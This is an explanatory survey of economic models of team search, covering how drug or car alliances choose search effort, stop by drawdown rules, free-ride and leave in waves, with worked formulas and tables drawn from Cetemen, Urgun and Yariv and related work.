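# How teams search together: effort, free-riding and departures in waves

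## What a search team is and which questions decide the model

A search team is a group of people or firms that look for something together, such as a better engine or a safer drug dose. Each member decides how much to spend on the search and when to stop. Economists study such teams with game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Searching as a team is a harder problem than searching alone because members can use what their partners find, which tempts each to leave the work to the others, and because every departure changes the search for those who stay.

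Suppose three drug companies share the trials of a new compound. They test doses in rising order and score each one by weighing its benefit against its harm. Any company can leave at any time and develop the best dose found so far. The task is to predict how much each company will put into the trials, when each will leave and which will leave together, given their costs and the way their efforts combine. A further question is how far the outcome falls short of what the three would achieve if they acted as one.

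### The parts of the model

Dose trials make a good example because neighbouring doses behave alike. Urgun and Yariv (2024) note in *Contiguous Search* that the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to raise a dose in steps. They add that a small step usually changes the score only a little, although the score does not steadily rise or fall with the dose. A company that has tested 30 milligrams therefore knows a good deal about 31 but little about 80.

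Economists represent this kind of search by a Brownian path, a continuous random path whose past movements do not help predict the next one. Each point along the path is a dose (or a design, or a version of a product), and the path's height there is the value of that dose. In the simplest version the path has no trend, so the best forecast of the next dose's value is the value of the present one. The forecast becomes less reliable further ahead.

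The idea comes from Callander (2011), *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error*, which studies a series of entrepreneurs who each choose one product after seeing the earlier choices and their outcomes. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) work through the model in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*. The ideal outcome is zero, and an entrepreneur's loss is the square of the outcome's distance from it. The one product known at the start has an outcome above zero, and the path slopes downward on average, by |μ| per unit of distance along it, with random movements of size σ. To get closer to zero, an entrepreneur has to try something further along the path, but the outcome of a longer jump is less certain. The best compromise is to aim for an expected outcome of σ²/(2|μ|), which is above zero. If the known product is already that close, nobody tries anything new. Once a jump lands below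 zero, later entrepreneurs may try products between the last one above zero and the first one below it. Eventually they settle for the best product they have found.

Each of these entrepreneurs chooses only once, but a drug company and its partners go on choosing for years. *Collective Progress* (Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv, 2022) adapts the path to that situation. Its searchers move along the path without skipping any part. If X is the current result and M is the best so far, the gap is M − X. For example, if successive doses score 0, 4, 9, 6 and 2 (invented numbers), the best result is 9, the current one is 2 and the gap is 7. A company that leaves now takes the 9. Those that stay are betting that the path will climb back above 9, and the wider the gap, the longer the climb is likely to take. Members therefore leave after bad results. They follow a drawdown rule, stopping when the gap reaches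 a fixed size. In the older theory of job search, where each offer is independent of the last, people instead stop at the first offer that is good enough.

The members still searching at a given moment form the alliance. Each of them chooses a search scope, which is what that member adds to the size of the path's random movements, and pays a running cost that rises with it. The alliance's scope σ̂ combines the members' scopes, in the simplest case by adding them up, and the current result then moves according to

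dX = σ̂ dB,

where dB is the movement of a standard Brownian path over an instant. A larger scope makes large gains and large losses both more likely. That is worth paying for, since members keep the best result and can ignore the others. At a constant scope, the expected best result after a time t is σ̂√(2t/π), or about 0.8 σ̂√t, if the search starts from zero. Doubling the scope doubles this figure, while doubling the time raises it by only about 41 per cent. One can also read a larger scope as faster travel along the same path, covering a distance of σ̂² per unit of time. The 2021 version of *Collective Progress* uses the word scope and the version published in 2023 the word speed for the same quantity.

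A member who leaves receives the best result found up to that moment, minus everything it has spent. It gains nothing from what the others find later. Cetemen and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that patents, and factories built around one technology, make it costly for firms to adopt a later discovery.

A member's strategy sets its scope and its rule for leaving. A best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the others do, and in an equilibrium every member plays a best response to the others. Most of this work covers Markov equilibria, in which strategies depend only on the current state, which here consists of the current result, the best result and the alliance. A company therefore can't slow down this month to punish a partner for slacking last month. The benchmark is a planner, an imagined decision maker who sets everyone's scope and leaving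 time to maximise the sum of their payoffs.

The equilibrium differs from the plan mainly because of free-riding, which means that members search less because they share in the results or information from others' search. Suppose one more unit of effort would cost a company 10 and be worth 6 to each of the three companies. No company makes the effort, since it would pay 10 to get 6. A planner would order it, since the effort is worth 18 to the three together and costs only 10.

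However, Bolton and Harris (1999) found in *Strategic Experimentation* that the prospect of others' future experiments can also make a player experiment more now, to bring those experiments forward. Because of this encouragement effect, a player may keep searching when prospects are so poor that a lone searcher would give up, since a success would lead the others to search more and the player would share in what they learn. Cetemen and colleagues use the same name for the simpler effect that a member of an alliance searches for longer than it would alone because it also gains from its partners' efforts. The two effects differ because nobody who has left can return in Cetemen and colleagues' model, so a success cannot bring them back to the search.

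### Four questions that select a model

One question that decides the model is whether the team is looking for better results or testing whether one option is good. The three drug companies are looking for better results. If they already had a single dose and wanted to know whether it works at all, they would be playing a bandit game (named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine), in which players divide effort between a safe option of known value and a risky one of unknown value. The state is then a belief, the probability that the risky option is good, and a player who follows a cutoff stops experimenting when the belief falls below it. Suppose a good drug produces a success in 20 per cent of trials and a bad drug never does. Starting from a belief of 50 per cent, one failed trial lowers it to 44 per cent and a second to 39, while a single success proves that the drug is good. On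 a Brownian path, the team knows the value of each dose it has tested but remains uncertain about the doses further on, whatever results it has seen.

The model also depends on whether members see each other's results or only each other's actions. When results are public, everyone holds the same belief, or sees the same gap. A member who sees only actions has to guess the results, and a partner who continues seems to have had good news. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, compare the two cases for two players who take turns choosing between a safe option and a risky one. The players run too few experiments when results are public, and at least as many when results are private. With private results, in equilibria where neither player randomises, players who keep failing stop only after at least the socially optimal number of experiments and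 at most twice that number, so hiding results can lead to too much search.

Other teams have the reverse arrangement. Co-authors, for example, may see each other's output but not the hours behind it. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a game of this kind in which the team is waiting for a breakthrough, and members work harder than they would if effort were visible. When effort is visible, members can gain by shirking, because partners who know that a colleague did not try have less reason to become pessimistic about the project and so work more later on.

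Whether leaving is final matters just as much. In the model by Cetemen and colleagues it is, so alliances can only shrink, and the questions are who leaves first and whether several members leave at once, which they call an exit wave. Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, lets players switch back and forth between exploring the path and earning money from the best technology on it. A discovery can then lead partners who had stopped exploring to resume, and the encouragement effect of Bolton and Harris appears in every Markov equilibrium that Li considers. Theorists sometimes make departure final for convenience. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille did so in 2007 to solve a game with hidden results. According to Hörner and Skrzypacz, they acknowledged that their players would sometimes want to return.

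One question is whether each member decides alone when to stop or the group decides together. Albrecht, Anderson and Vroman (2010) studied search by a committee that votes on when to stop, and Strulovici (2010) studied experimentation under the same arrangement. Cetemen and colleagues cite both papers for showing when collective decisions hold a search back. If everyone has to stop together, there is no order of departures to predict, and the analysis focuses instead on whose preferences determine the stopping date.

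| The team wants | Members see | Leaving is | Who decides | Family of models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better results | Results and effort | Final | Each member | Path search with departures | Cetemen and colleagues |
| Better results | Results and effort | Reversible | Each member | Path search with pauses | Li |
| To test one option | Results and effort | Reversible | Each member | Bandit games | Bolton and Harris |
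| To test one option | Actions only | Final or reversible | Each member | Games with private results | Renault and colleagues |
| Either | Usually results | Joint | The group | Committee models | Strulovici |

The easiest mistake to make with this literature is to apply a result about testing one option to a team that builds on its own discoveries. In the bandit game that Keller, Rady and Cripps published in 2005, one success proves the risky option good. Hörner and Skrzypacz explain that in the game's symmetric equilibrium, if no success comes, the players together experiment no more than one player would alone. Cetemen and colleagues show that on a Brownian path, a company tolerates a wider gap in a larger alliance, at least when the members' efforts can replace one another and each extra unit of scope raises costs by at least as large a percentage as the last. Under those conditions, it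 would be wrong to infer from the bandit game that three of the drug companies would give up at the same gap as one.

The same mistake can arise over remedies. In some bandit games, players can reach the planner's outcome exactly if their strategies take account of the past, but in path search with final departures they generally cannot, because the others cannot punish a member that has left too early.

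The four questions do not always have clear answers for real alliances. Cetemen and colleagues motivate their model with the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles, in which US government agencies and three carmakers worked from 1993 to 2001 on a family car with up to three times the fuel economy of a 1994 model. The partners were looking for better results, and they agreed to share both the research and its achievements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles*. According to Access Magazine, the partnership narrowed many candidate technologies to a few in 1997, and each company then chose to develop a diesel-electric hybrid. By 2000, General Motors had the Precept, Ford the Prodigy and DaimlerChrysler the ESX3.

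The case fits so far, but the partnership ended for all three companies together, and because federal research money paid for part of it, the companies probably could not choose the date on their own. The case is therefore weak evidence about the order in which members leave. The Congressional Research Service also mentions problems in developing production prototypes, so what each company took away was still some way from a finished product.

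In the path model, a member who leaves gains nothing from later discoveries. None of the four questions covers this assumption, and a drug alliance can break it. When Lilly, Merck and Pfizer set up the Asian Cancer Research Group in 2010, Pfizer announced that the group would share its data freely with the scientific community. A company that left such a group would still learn from what the others found, as would companies that had never joined. This presumably makes leaving early more tempting than in the path model.

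### How the two lines of work met

Bolton and Harris began the study of bandit games with many players in 1999, and Keller, Rady and Cripps followed with a simpler game in 2005. Callander started a separate line of work in 2011 with search on a Brownian path, mostly about short-lived searchers with little or no reason to invest in knowledge for later. In 2021 Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv and, independently, Li combined the two lines by putting patient players with their own interests on a Brownian path. Both papers made the problem tractable by having the players move along the path continuously. Searchers who can jump, as Callander's can, leave stretches unexplored, and a patient searcher has to keep track of what each stretch might still hold. Bardhi and Callander, in a 2026 survey of the field quoted in Morozov's *Space Exploration* (2026), call the general problem of optimal search by a patient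 searcher among correlated options "daunting and largely open".

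## When a lone searcher should stop

Suppose a single drug company tests doses in order. The results follow a Brownian path with no trend and a fixed scope s, and the tests cost c per unit of time. The company can stop at any moment and keep the best result so far. It wants to maximize its expected result minus its expected costs. Urgun and Yariv (2020), in *Retrospective Search*, solve this problem and also let the searcher choose the scope.

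The search is worthwhile only because the company can go back to an earlier result. If it could keep only its latest result, more tests would cost money and gain it nothing on average, because the path has no trend, so it would stop at once.

### Why only the gap matters

The company knows how long it has searched, how much it has spent, its current result X and its best result M. It can ignore the time and the money, because the path's future movements do not depend on how long it has run, and the money is gone whatever the company does next.

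The choice to stop or continue depends only on the gap between X and M. One company might have a best result of 9 and a current result of 7, while another has 109 and 107. If both follow the same plan and their paths move in the same way, the second ends with exactly 100 more than the first. It has this extra 100 whether it stops or continues, so the two companies should make the same choice.

The further the company's current result falls below its best, the longer it takes and the more it costs to get back. The company should therefore follow a drawdown rule, stopping once that gap reaches a set size. Under this rule, the result at which it quits rises with its best result. If it stops at a gap of 2, it quits at 7 when its best result is 9, but at 10 when its best is 12.

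### How large the gap should be

Suppose the company starts with X = M = 0 and stops when the best result, M, is d above the current one, X. The path is continuous, so the gap is exactly d when the search ends. The path has no trend, and stopping at a fixed gap cannot change its average, so the expected final value of X is still 0. The expected best result is therefore d.

The expected duration follows from how fast the square of the gap grows. Over a very short time Δ, the path moves up or down by about h = s√Δ, with equal probability. A gap of z becomes z + h or z − h, and the average of their squares is z² + h², or z² + s²Δ. The squared gap therefore grows by s² per unit of time on average. This calculation fails when the gap is zero, because the gap cannot become negative, but the path spends a negligible share of its time there. The squared gap has to grow from 0 to d², so the expected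 duration is d²/s². *The Brownian Drawdown Process* (2023) gives another way to see this. The gap behaves exactly like a Brownian path's distance from its starting point, so the search lasts as long as such a path takes to get d away in either direction.

The expected payoff is

d − c·d²/s².

Tolerating a slightly wider gap adds 1 to the expected result for each unit of gap and 2cd/s² to the expected cost. The two are equal at

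D = s²/(2c),

which is the best drawdown size. The payoff is then D/2, so the company spends half of its expected result on the search. For s = 1 and c = 3, D is 1/6.

| Gap at which the company stops | Expected best result | Expected duration | Expected cost | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.063 |
| 1/6 | 0.167 | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.188 | 0.063 |
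| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0 |

A company that stops too late, waiting for twice the best gap, finds better results on average, but its costs use up the whole gain.

Individual searches differ widely from these averages. Lehoczky's *Formulas for Stopped Diffusion Processes with Stopping Times Based on the Maximum* (1977) shows that the best result found by the time a search stops follows an exponential distribution. About 63 per cent of searches therefore end with a best result below the average, and about 5 per cent end with one more than three times the average.

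Urgun and Yariv also state that a search's expected result does not depend on its length. This does not follow from the fair-game argument, which applies to the average over all searches, not to searches of a given length. A formula in the appendix of *Forward-looking experimentation of correlated alternatives* (Wong, 2025) contradicts this claim. In the notation used here, searches that end with a best result of m last (2dm + d²)/(3s²) on average. With the numbers above, a search that finds nothing better than its starting point takes about 0.009 units of time, and one that ends with twice the average result takes 0.046. Longer searches tend to end with better results because each new best result gives the company a reason to go on.

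### The value of continuing from a given gap

A company in the middle of its search needs the same calculation from a gap of z. Suppose that it will stop when the gap reaches D. Its current result is M − z, and because the path is a fair game, this is also the expected current result at the end. The best result will then be D higher, at M − z + D on average. The expected further gain is therefore

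D − z.

The squared gap has to grow from z² to D², at an average rate of s², so the expected further time is

(D² − z²)/s².

Both formulas hold for any fixed stopping gap, not only the best one. This makes them useful for teams, where the drawdown sizes also depend on who else is still searching.

Suppose the company in the example has reached a gap of 1/12, halfway to the gap of 1/6 at which it stops. It has an even chance of getting back to its best result before it stops. It can expect to gain another 1/12 and to search for another 1/48 of a unit of time, at a cost of 1/16. Continuing is therefore worth 1/12 − 1/16 = 1/48, a quarter of what the search was worth at the start.

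When D is the best drawdown size, the value of continuing from a gap of z simplifies to c(D − z)²/s². This is positive at every gap below D, so the company has no reason to stop earlier. It also should not wait for a wider gap d, because continuing from D would add d − D to the expected result but cost (d − D)(d + D)/(2D), which is always more.

### Choosing the scope

So far the scope has been fixed. If the company can choose it, the cost becomes a function c(s). Since the search covers a distance of s² per unit of time, each unit of distance costs c(s)/s². The company cannot change the results that lie along the path. It can only change how much it pays to reach them, so it should choose the scope with the lowest cost per unit of distance. Setting the derivative of c(s)/s² to zero gives

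2c(s)/c′(s) = s,

where c′(s) is the cost of a little more scope.

For example, suppose the cost of searching at scope s is 1.5 + 1.5s⁴. The fixed part could be a laboratory's rent, which is a reason to work fast, and the other part rises steeply as the company hurries. A unit of distance costs 3 at a scope of 1 and about 6.4 at half or twice that scope. The best scope is 1, which gives the cost of 3 and the drawdown size of 1/6 used above.

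The condition for s doesn't include the gap or the best result, so the company should keep the same scope throughout, without cutting back after bad results or spending more when it gets close to a new best. Urgun and Yariv point out that mineral prospectors have sampled fixed amounts at fixed depths since the 1950s, whatever they had found so far. This fits the result but only weakly supports it, since a fixed schedule also makes samples easier to compare.

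A searcher who keeps only a share α of the final result but pays all the costs stops sooner, at a gap of αs²/(2c). The scope stays the same because the share affects what the search is worth, not the cheapest way to cover the distance. Urgun and Yariv's later paper, *Contiguous Search*, considers an investor who cannot observe the searcher's scope or results and offers a share together with a running wage. The wage affects the scope because it offsets part of the running cost. When costs rise exponentially with scope, the best such contract produces 24 per cent less total value than a searcher who works alone and keeps everything.

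### Why independent draws lead to a different rule

Weitzman (1979) studied a searcher who faces a set of closed boxes. Each box contains an unknown prize from a known distribution, and opening it costs money. A box's reservation price is the prize in hand at which the expected improvement from opening the box equals the cost. As Urgun and Yariv summarise the solution, reservation prices determine the order in which the searcher opens the boxes, and the search ends when the best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box.

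Suppose each box costs 2 to open and holds a prize between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. The reservation price is 80, because a new box has a one in five chance of beating 80 and beats it by 10 on average when it does, so the expected gain equals the cost of opening it. A searcher who has found 60, 35 and 10 should open another box, since the best prize so far is below 80 and the low prizes don't change the odds for the next box. If the same three results came from a Brownian path, the latest would be 50 below the best, and the next few would probably be poor too.

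Even when draws are independent, bad results can matter if the searcher does not know the distribution and has to learn it. Urgun and Yariv discuss such a model by Rothschild (1974), in which poor draws suggest that later ones will be poor too. The searcher still stops when a result is good enough, but that standard can change during the search. Morozov found in a laboratory experiment that people seem to notice when neighbouring options are alike.

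### Discounting and the timing of payoffs

In the calculations above, a good drug is worth as much in ten years as it is today. *Contiguous Search* adds a discount rate r, so that a payoff received after time t counts for e^(−rt) of its value. Urgun and Yariv conclude that an impatient searcher stops at a smaller gap, which still doesn't depend on the best result so far. They also find that the searcher's speed (called scope in the earlier paper) is U-shaped in the gap, highest when the searcher is about to find a new best result or about to quit, and lowest halfway between. They explain that in the middle both events are far off and heavily discounted, so saving on today's costs matters more. They compare this with the goal-gradient hypothesis in psychology, which says that people work harder as they near a goal.

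However, the U shape conflicts with the model's own equation for the value of search. Let V be that value and V″ its curvature in the current result. While the search continues, the interest on V has to equal what the path's random movements add to it, minus the running cost:

rV = ½s²V″ − c(s).

The best speed satisfies sV″ = c′(s), and substituting this gives

rV = ½s·c′(s) − c(s).

The left-hand side of the equation increases as the current result rises back towards the best one, because the search is then worth more. The right-hand side increases with s around the best speed, so the speed should rise steadily as the gap closes, with no second peak near quitting. When r is zero, the equation gives the constant scope derived above.

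Discounting also makes the constant gap doubtful. The argument for it was that adding 100 to every result changes nothing, but a company that discounts loses interest on that 100 for as long as it searches. The more valuable its best result, the more it loses by waiting, so the gap it tolerates should shrink as its best result improves. Cetemen and colleagues' model of teams builds on the results without discounting, which neither problem affects.

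Wong studies a firm that tries ever larger sizes and earns the profit from its current size while it searches. It also pays a learning cost that rises with how fast it moves to new sizes. As in the other models, the firm stops when its profit falls a fixed gap below the best it has found, and it returns to the size that earned that profit. The gap stays constant despite discounting, because adding 100 to the profit at every size adds 100 at every moment, whether or not the firm explores.

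The firm explores faster as the gap widens. A firm that explores at a gap of z gives up z in profit at every moment, so a wider gap gives it more reason to get through a bad stretch quickly. A wider gap also makes further exploration less valuable, which is a reason to slow down, but Wong proves that the lost profit always matters more. If the gap widens by 1, the firm gives up 1 more in profit, but the value of exploring falls by less than 1 because the firm can still return to its best size. The firm also explores faster and tolerates a wider gap when it is more patient, when learning is cheaper, and when the path is more volatile or has a better trend.

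The right response to bad results therefore depends on when the searcher gets paid. A drug company that earns nothing until it launches a product is closer to Urgun and Yariv's searcher, and a restaurant that tries out a new menu on paying customers is closer to Wong's.

### Risk aversion and trends

A risk-averse company values each further improvement less than the one before. Let u′(M) be the value of one more unit of result to a company whose best result is M. The company should stop when the gap between its best and current results reaches somewhat less than u′(M)s²/(2c), which is the earlier formula multiplied by u′(M). The gap is smaller than this product because later improvements will be worth even less. It is no longer constant and shrinks as M rises.

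Urgun and Yariv go further for a standard family of risk-averse preferences (those with constant relative risk aversion) and state that above some level of M the company quits as soon as it reaches a new best result. Obłój, in *The maximality principle revisited*, reports the opposite, that stopping at a new best result is never optimal if a higher one would be worth anything more. The formulas above support Obłój. A company that stops at a very small gap d gains about u′(M)d and pays cd²/s². The gain is larger when d is small enough, so the gap can become tiny but does not close completely.

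A trend changes the size of the gap but leaves it constant. If the path rises by μ per unit of time on average, the expected best result at a stopping gap of d is

(s²/2μ)(e^(2μd/s²) − 1),

according to *On the adjustment coefficient, drawdowns and Lundberg-type bounds for random walk* (2008). The final current result is lower by d. Since the path gains μ per unit of time on average, dividing that final result by μ gives the expected duration. Maximising the payoff then gives a drawdown size of

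(s²/2μ)·ln(c/(c − μ)), if μ is below c.

With s = 1 and c = 3, the company stops at a gap of 0.167 when there is no trend, 0.203 when the trend is 1, and 0.144 when it is −1. If the trend is at least as large as the search cost, the path rises fast enough to cover that cost, and the company never has a reason to stop.

### The mathematics of stopped maxima

Mathematicians studied the drawdown rule long before economists applied it to search. In *A Stopped Brownian Motion Formula*, Taylor (1975) derived a formula for the joint distribution of a path's value and the elapsed time when it first falls a given amount below its maximum. The formula covers paths with any trend, and Taylor mentions applications in process control and financial management. Lehoczky extended the work to paths whose trend and volatility depend on their current value.

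Azéma and Yor (1979) considered a wider class of rules, which stop the path when it falls to a level that depends on its maximum so far. They used these rules to give the stopped path a chosen distribution. Obłój reports that Dubins and Schwarz solved the problem with a constant cost and found that the best rule belongs to this class.

Peskir (1998) dealt with costs that vary with the current result. The method leads to a differential equation for the level at which to stop, but the equation has many solutions. In the simple problem with a constant cost, let G(M) be the gap that the company tolerates when its best result is M. The equation is then

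G′(M) = 1 − D/G(M), with D = s²/(2c).

If G starts below D, it shrinks to zero as M rises, and the company would eventually stop at a new best result, which cannot be optimal. If G starts above D, it keeps growing, and the company becomes more and more patient for no reason. The constant G = D is the smallest gap that never closes. It is the correct solution by Peskir's maximality principle, under which the right stopping level is the highest one that always stays below the best result.

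If no solution stays below the best result, the searcher can make its expected payoff as large as it likes. *On the applicability of the maximality principle in optimal stopping* (2025) constructs a problem to which the principle does not apply.

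## How much each member searches while the team is intact

A lone searcher chooses the scope that minimizes the cost per unit of distance along the path. A team member faces nearly the same problem, except that partners also move the search forward at no cost to that member. Cetemen and colleagues show how much each member searches in this case.

In the simplest version of the model, the team's scope is the sum of its members' scopes, each member bears only the cost of its own, and a member who leaves keeps the best result to date. A result is worth the same to every member, and no member discounts the future or is averse to risk. Each member has to keep its scope between a minimum above zero and some maximum. Even the minimum has a cost, so nobody can stay in the team without searching and incurring a cost. Costs can differ between members, and each further unit of scope costs at least as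 much as the one before.

### The effort condition

Suppose the three drug companies search with scopes s₁, s₂ and s₃, which add up to S. Together they cover a distance of S² per unit of time, while the first company pays c₁(s₁). Its own cost per unit of distance is therefore

c₁(s₁)/S².

The company takes its partners' scopes as given and chooses s₁ to make this cost as low as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives c₁′(s₁)·S² = 2S·c₁(s₁), or

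2c₁(s₁)/c₁′(s₁) = S.

The other two companies reason in the same way, so in equilibrium 2cᵢ(sᵢ)/cᵢ′(sᵢ) equals the total scope for every member i.

A lone searcher that raises its scope by 1 per cent covers about 2 per cent more distance in the same time, so it should keep raising its scope until another 1 per cent would add 2 per cent to its costs. If a company that supplies a third of the team's scope raises its own scope by 1 per cent, the team covers only two-thirds of 1 per cent more distance. The company therefore stops when another 1 per cent would add two-thirds of 1 per cent to its costs.

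Multiplying all of a company's costs by ten does not change its scope, because c and c′ rise in the same proportion. Fast search becomes ten times as expensive, but so does each extra day of slow search. A proportional rise in costs makes a company leave earlier but does not slow its search.

### Why good and bad results do not change effort

Urgun and Yariv's argument that a lone searcher should keep its scope constant also applies to a team member. Searching faster does not change what lies along the path, so it cannot affect whether a new best result or a departure comes first.

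The equation used earlier for the value of search, V, and its curvature, V″, leads to the same conclusion. Without discounting, and while nobody leaves, it becomes for each member

½S²V″ = cᵢ(sᵢ).

The best scope satisfies S·V″ = cᵢ′(sᵢ). Dividing the first equation by the second removes V″, and the effort condition is all that remains.

Expecting to stay on after a partner leaves does not change how much a company searches now, even though its search will become more expensive later. In the proof by Cetemen and colleagues, these later prospects only add a term to V that is linear in the current result. Because a linear term has no curvature, it does not affect the company's present effort. Effort also stays the same in an extension where the second of two members to leave receives only a fraction of its best result because a competitor is already in the market.

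### What happens as the team grows or shrinks

Suppose the cost of searching at scope s is k·exp(s²), where k can differ between members. Then c′ is 2s·c, and the effort condition becomes 1/s = S, where S is the team's total scope. This holds for every member, so all n members choose the same scope, and 1/s = ns. Each therefore chooses 1/√n, and the total is √n.

| Team | Each member's scope | Total scope | Distance per unit of time | Each member's cost per unit of time | Each member's cost per unit of distance |
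|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.72k | 2.72k |
| Two members | 0.707 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.65k | 0.82k |
| Three members | 0.577 | 1.73 | 3 | 1.40k | 0.47k |
| Three members at their solo level | 1 | 3 | 9 | 2.72k | 0.30k |

Three companies together search only 1.73 times as hard as one company alone, because each does 42 per cent less than it would on its own. If all three kept to their solo level, the team would cover three times as much ground as a lone company, and each company's cost per unit of distance would be lower than in equilibrium. But no company would choose to stay at that level, because if the other two searched at the solo scope of 1, it would do best to cut its scope to 0.41, lowering its cost per unit of distance from 0.30k to 0.20k.

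If two members have to search at their solo scope throughout, the first to leave is better off than in the ordinary equilibrium. This is because the solo scope gives the lowest cost per unit of distance when both members use it, at 0.68k in the example against 0.82k for the equilibrium scope. In *Supplementary Material for “Collective Progress”*, Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv (2022) wrongly conclude that the first to leave is worse off, because they assume that the equilibrium scope gives the lowest cost. A later part of the same supplement also finds that the solo scope is the best fixed scope for the pair.

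Despite the free-riding, every member is better off in the team than alone, because a member could always follow its solo plan and still benefit from its partners' search.

Suppose one of the three companies has a much higher k than the others and so leaves first. (If k were the same for all three, they would leave together.) The remaining two each raise their scope from 0.577 to 0.707, but the total scope falls from 1.73 to 1.41. Each spends 18 per cent more per month, but together they take 18 months to cover a stretch of path that three companies would have covered in a year.

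### Which costs lead to this pattern

Cetemen and colleagues prove that when a member leaves, each remaining member's scope rises and the team's total scope falls if costs are log-convex and solutions are interior. Costs are log-convex if each extra unit of scope raises them by at least as large a percentage as the one before, so that the ratio of cost to marginal cost, c/c′, never rises with scope. A solution is interior if no member is at their minimum or maximum scope.

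The proof is short when the percentage strictly increases. Suppose a member left and the total did not fall. By the effort condition, everyone who stayed would search no harder than before. But fewer members, none searching harder, cannot produce as large a total, so the total must fall. The effort condition then requires each remaining member to search more.

The same property makes the equilibrium easy to find when members have different costs. For any guess at the total scope, the effort condition gives each member's scope. A higher guess lowers the sum of these scopes, so only one guess equals the resulting sum.

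How much members free-ride depends on how quickly the percentage rises. With the laboratory costs used earlier for the lone searcher, 1.5 + 1.5s⁴, each of three members chooses a scope of 0.67 instead of 1, for a total of about 2.

Purely exponential costs, k·exp(s), are a borderline case. Every extra unit of scope raises them by the same percentage, and c and c′ are equal, so the effort condition is 2 = S for every member. In a team of three, this means the scopes must add up to 2, but it doesn't determine how the members divide that total. Each could choose 0.67, or one could choose 1.8 and the others 0.1 each. In the second case, the first member has a cost of 6.05k per unit of time and the others 1.11k each, but none of them can gain by changing its scope alone. When a member leaves, the total stays at 2 because the others make up for all the lost effort.

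In the 2021 draft, Cetemen and colleagues write that log-convex costs guarantee a single solution. This is true only if the percentage by which cost rises with each extra unit of scope strictly increases. Exponential costs are log-convex, but their percentage is constant. Cetemen and colleagues also use a theorem to argue that members keep to one solution while the team is intact, even if there are several. They drop this argument in the July 2022 version and note that members could use the results to coordinate, for example by having one company do most of the work when the gap is small and another when it is large. To rule this out, they assume that the environment is regular, which means roughly that the members' equations are different enough to determine every scope. They acknowledge in the supplement that exponential costs fail this test, but still use them to illustrate exit waves,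 with everyone in the team choosing the same scope. They also show that more than one equilibrium can remain after selecting the fastest, or those that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else.

Members of a large team may want to search at a smaller scope than is possible. Suppose that members with costs of k·exp(s²) cannot search at a scope below 0.25. In a team of 16, each member chooses 0.25. In a team of 25, each would prefer 0.2 but has to search at 0.25, so the total is 6.25 instead of 5. If one of the 25 leaves, the others stay at 0.25.

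### When a more expensive partner is better

Effort depends on the ratio of c to c′, so a company can gain from a partner whose search costs more. Suppose a company with costs of 10·exp(s²) can team up with one of two others, the first with costs of exp(s²) and the second with costs of 5·exp(s²/2). At any scope up to about 1.3, the second has a higher total cost and a higher cost for each extra unit of scope.

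With the cheaper partner, both companies choose a scope of 0.707. With the more expensive one, the first company chooses 0.577 and its partner 1.15, for a total of 1.73, and the first company's cost per unit of distance falls from 8.2 to 4.7. The more expensive partner has high costs even when it searches slowly, so it has a strong reason to finish the search quickly. Cetemen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for cases where the first company is also the first to leave.

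### Members who need each other's work

When scopes add up, one company's work can replace another's. This is less realistic if one company designs the compounds and another tests them, since neither gets far alone. The 2021 draft mostly keeps to simple addition, but in the July 2022 version Cetemen and colleagues allow scopes to combine in other ways. The general effort condition is

(2cᵢ(sᵢ)/cᵢ′(sᵢ)) · ∂S/∂sᵢ = S,

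where ∂S/∂sᵢ is the amount that one more unit of member i's scope adds to the team's. With simple addition it equals 1.

Their main example is a standard formula in economics, known as constant elasticity of substitution:

S = (w₁s₁^ρ + … + wₙsₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weights w add up to 1 in the full team. When ρ is 1 and the weights are equal, S is the average of the members' scopes, and members choose the same scopes as under simple addition. At lower values of ρ, one member can less easily make up for another, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, S approaches the smallest scope of any member.

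If members have equal weights and their costs differ only by a constant factor, ρ does not affect how much they search. In a team of three, each member accounts for a third of the effect of a joint increase in scope whatever the value of ρ, so with costs of k·exp(s²) each chooses a scope of 0.577. Complementarities change effort when one member's costs rise more steeply than another's.

Cetemen and colleagues illustrate this with two members whose costs are exp(s) and exp(αs), where α is above 1. The scopes below solve their equations for a second member with moderately higher costs (α = 2) and one with much higher costs (α = 10).

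| ρ | Cheap member, α = 2 | Expensive member, α = 2 | Team, α = 2 | Cheap member, α = 10 | Expensive member, α = 10 | Team, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.82 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| −1 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| −5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

At a ρ of 0.5, the member with higher search costs leaves most of the work to the lower-cost member. If the higher-cost member's costs become even steeper, the lower-cost member works harder to compensate. At negative values of ρ, the higher-cost member does a larger share of the work because the team cannot get far without it. If its costs become steeper, the lower-cost member also cuts back, since its own effort now achieves less.

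Complementarities therefore make the division of work more equal, but they do not speed up the team. Cetemen and colleagues call them a limited "remedy" for free-riding. Part of the slowdown comes from the formula for team scope, which gives a lower value at a lower ρ even if members' scopes stay the same.

The formula also gives misleading results when a member leaves a team with a negative ρ. Cetemen and colleagues write that larger alliances are faster under it, but this is true only when ρ is positive. If three members with equal weights each search at a scope of 1, the team's scope is 1. With a ρ of −1, removing one member raises it to 1.5, even though the other two search exactly as before. In a footnote, they suggest choosing new weights for each alliance and adding a factor that grows with its size, which would avoid the problem.

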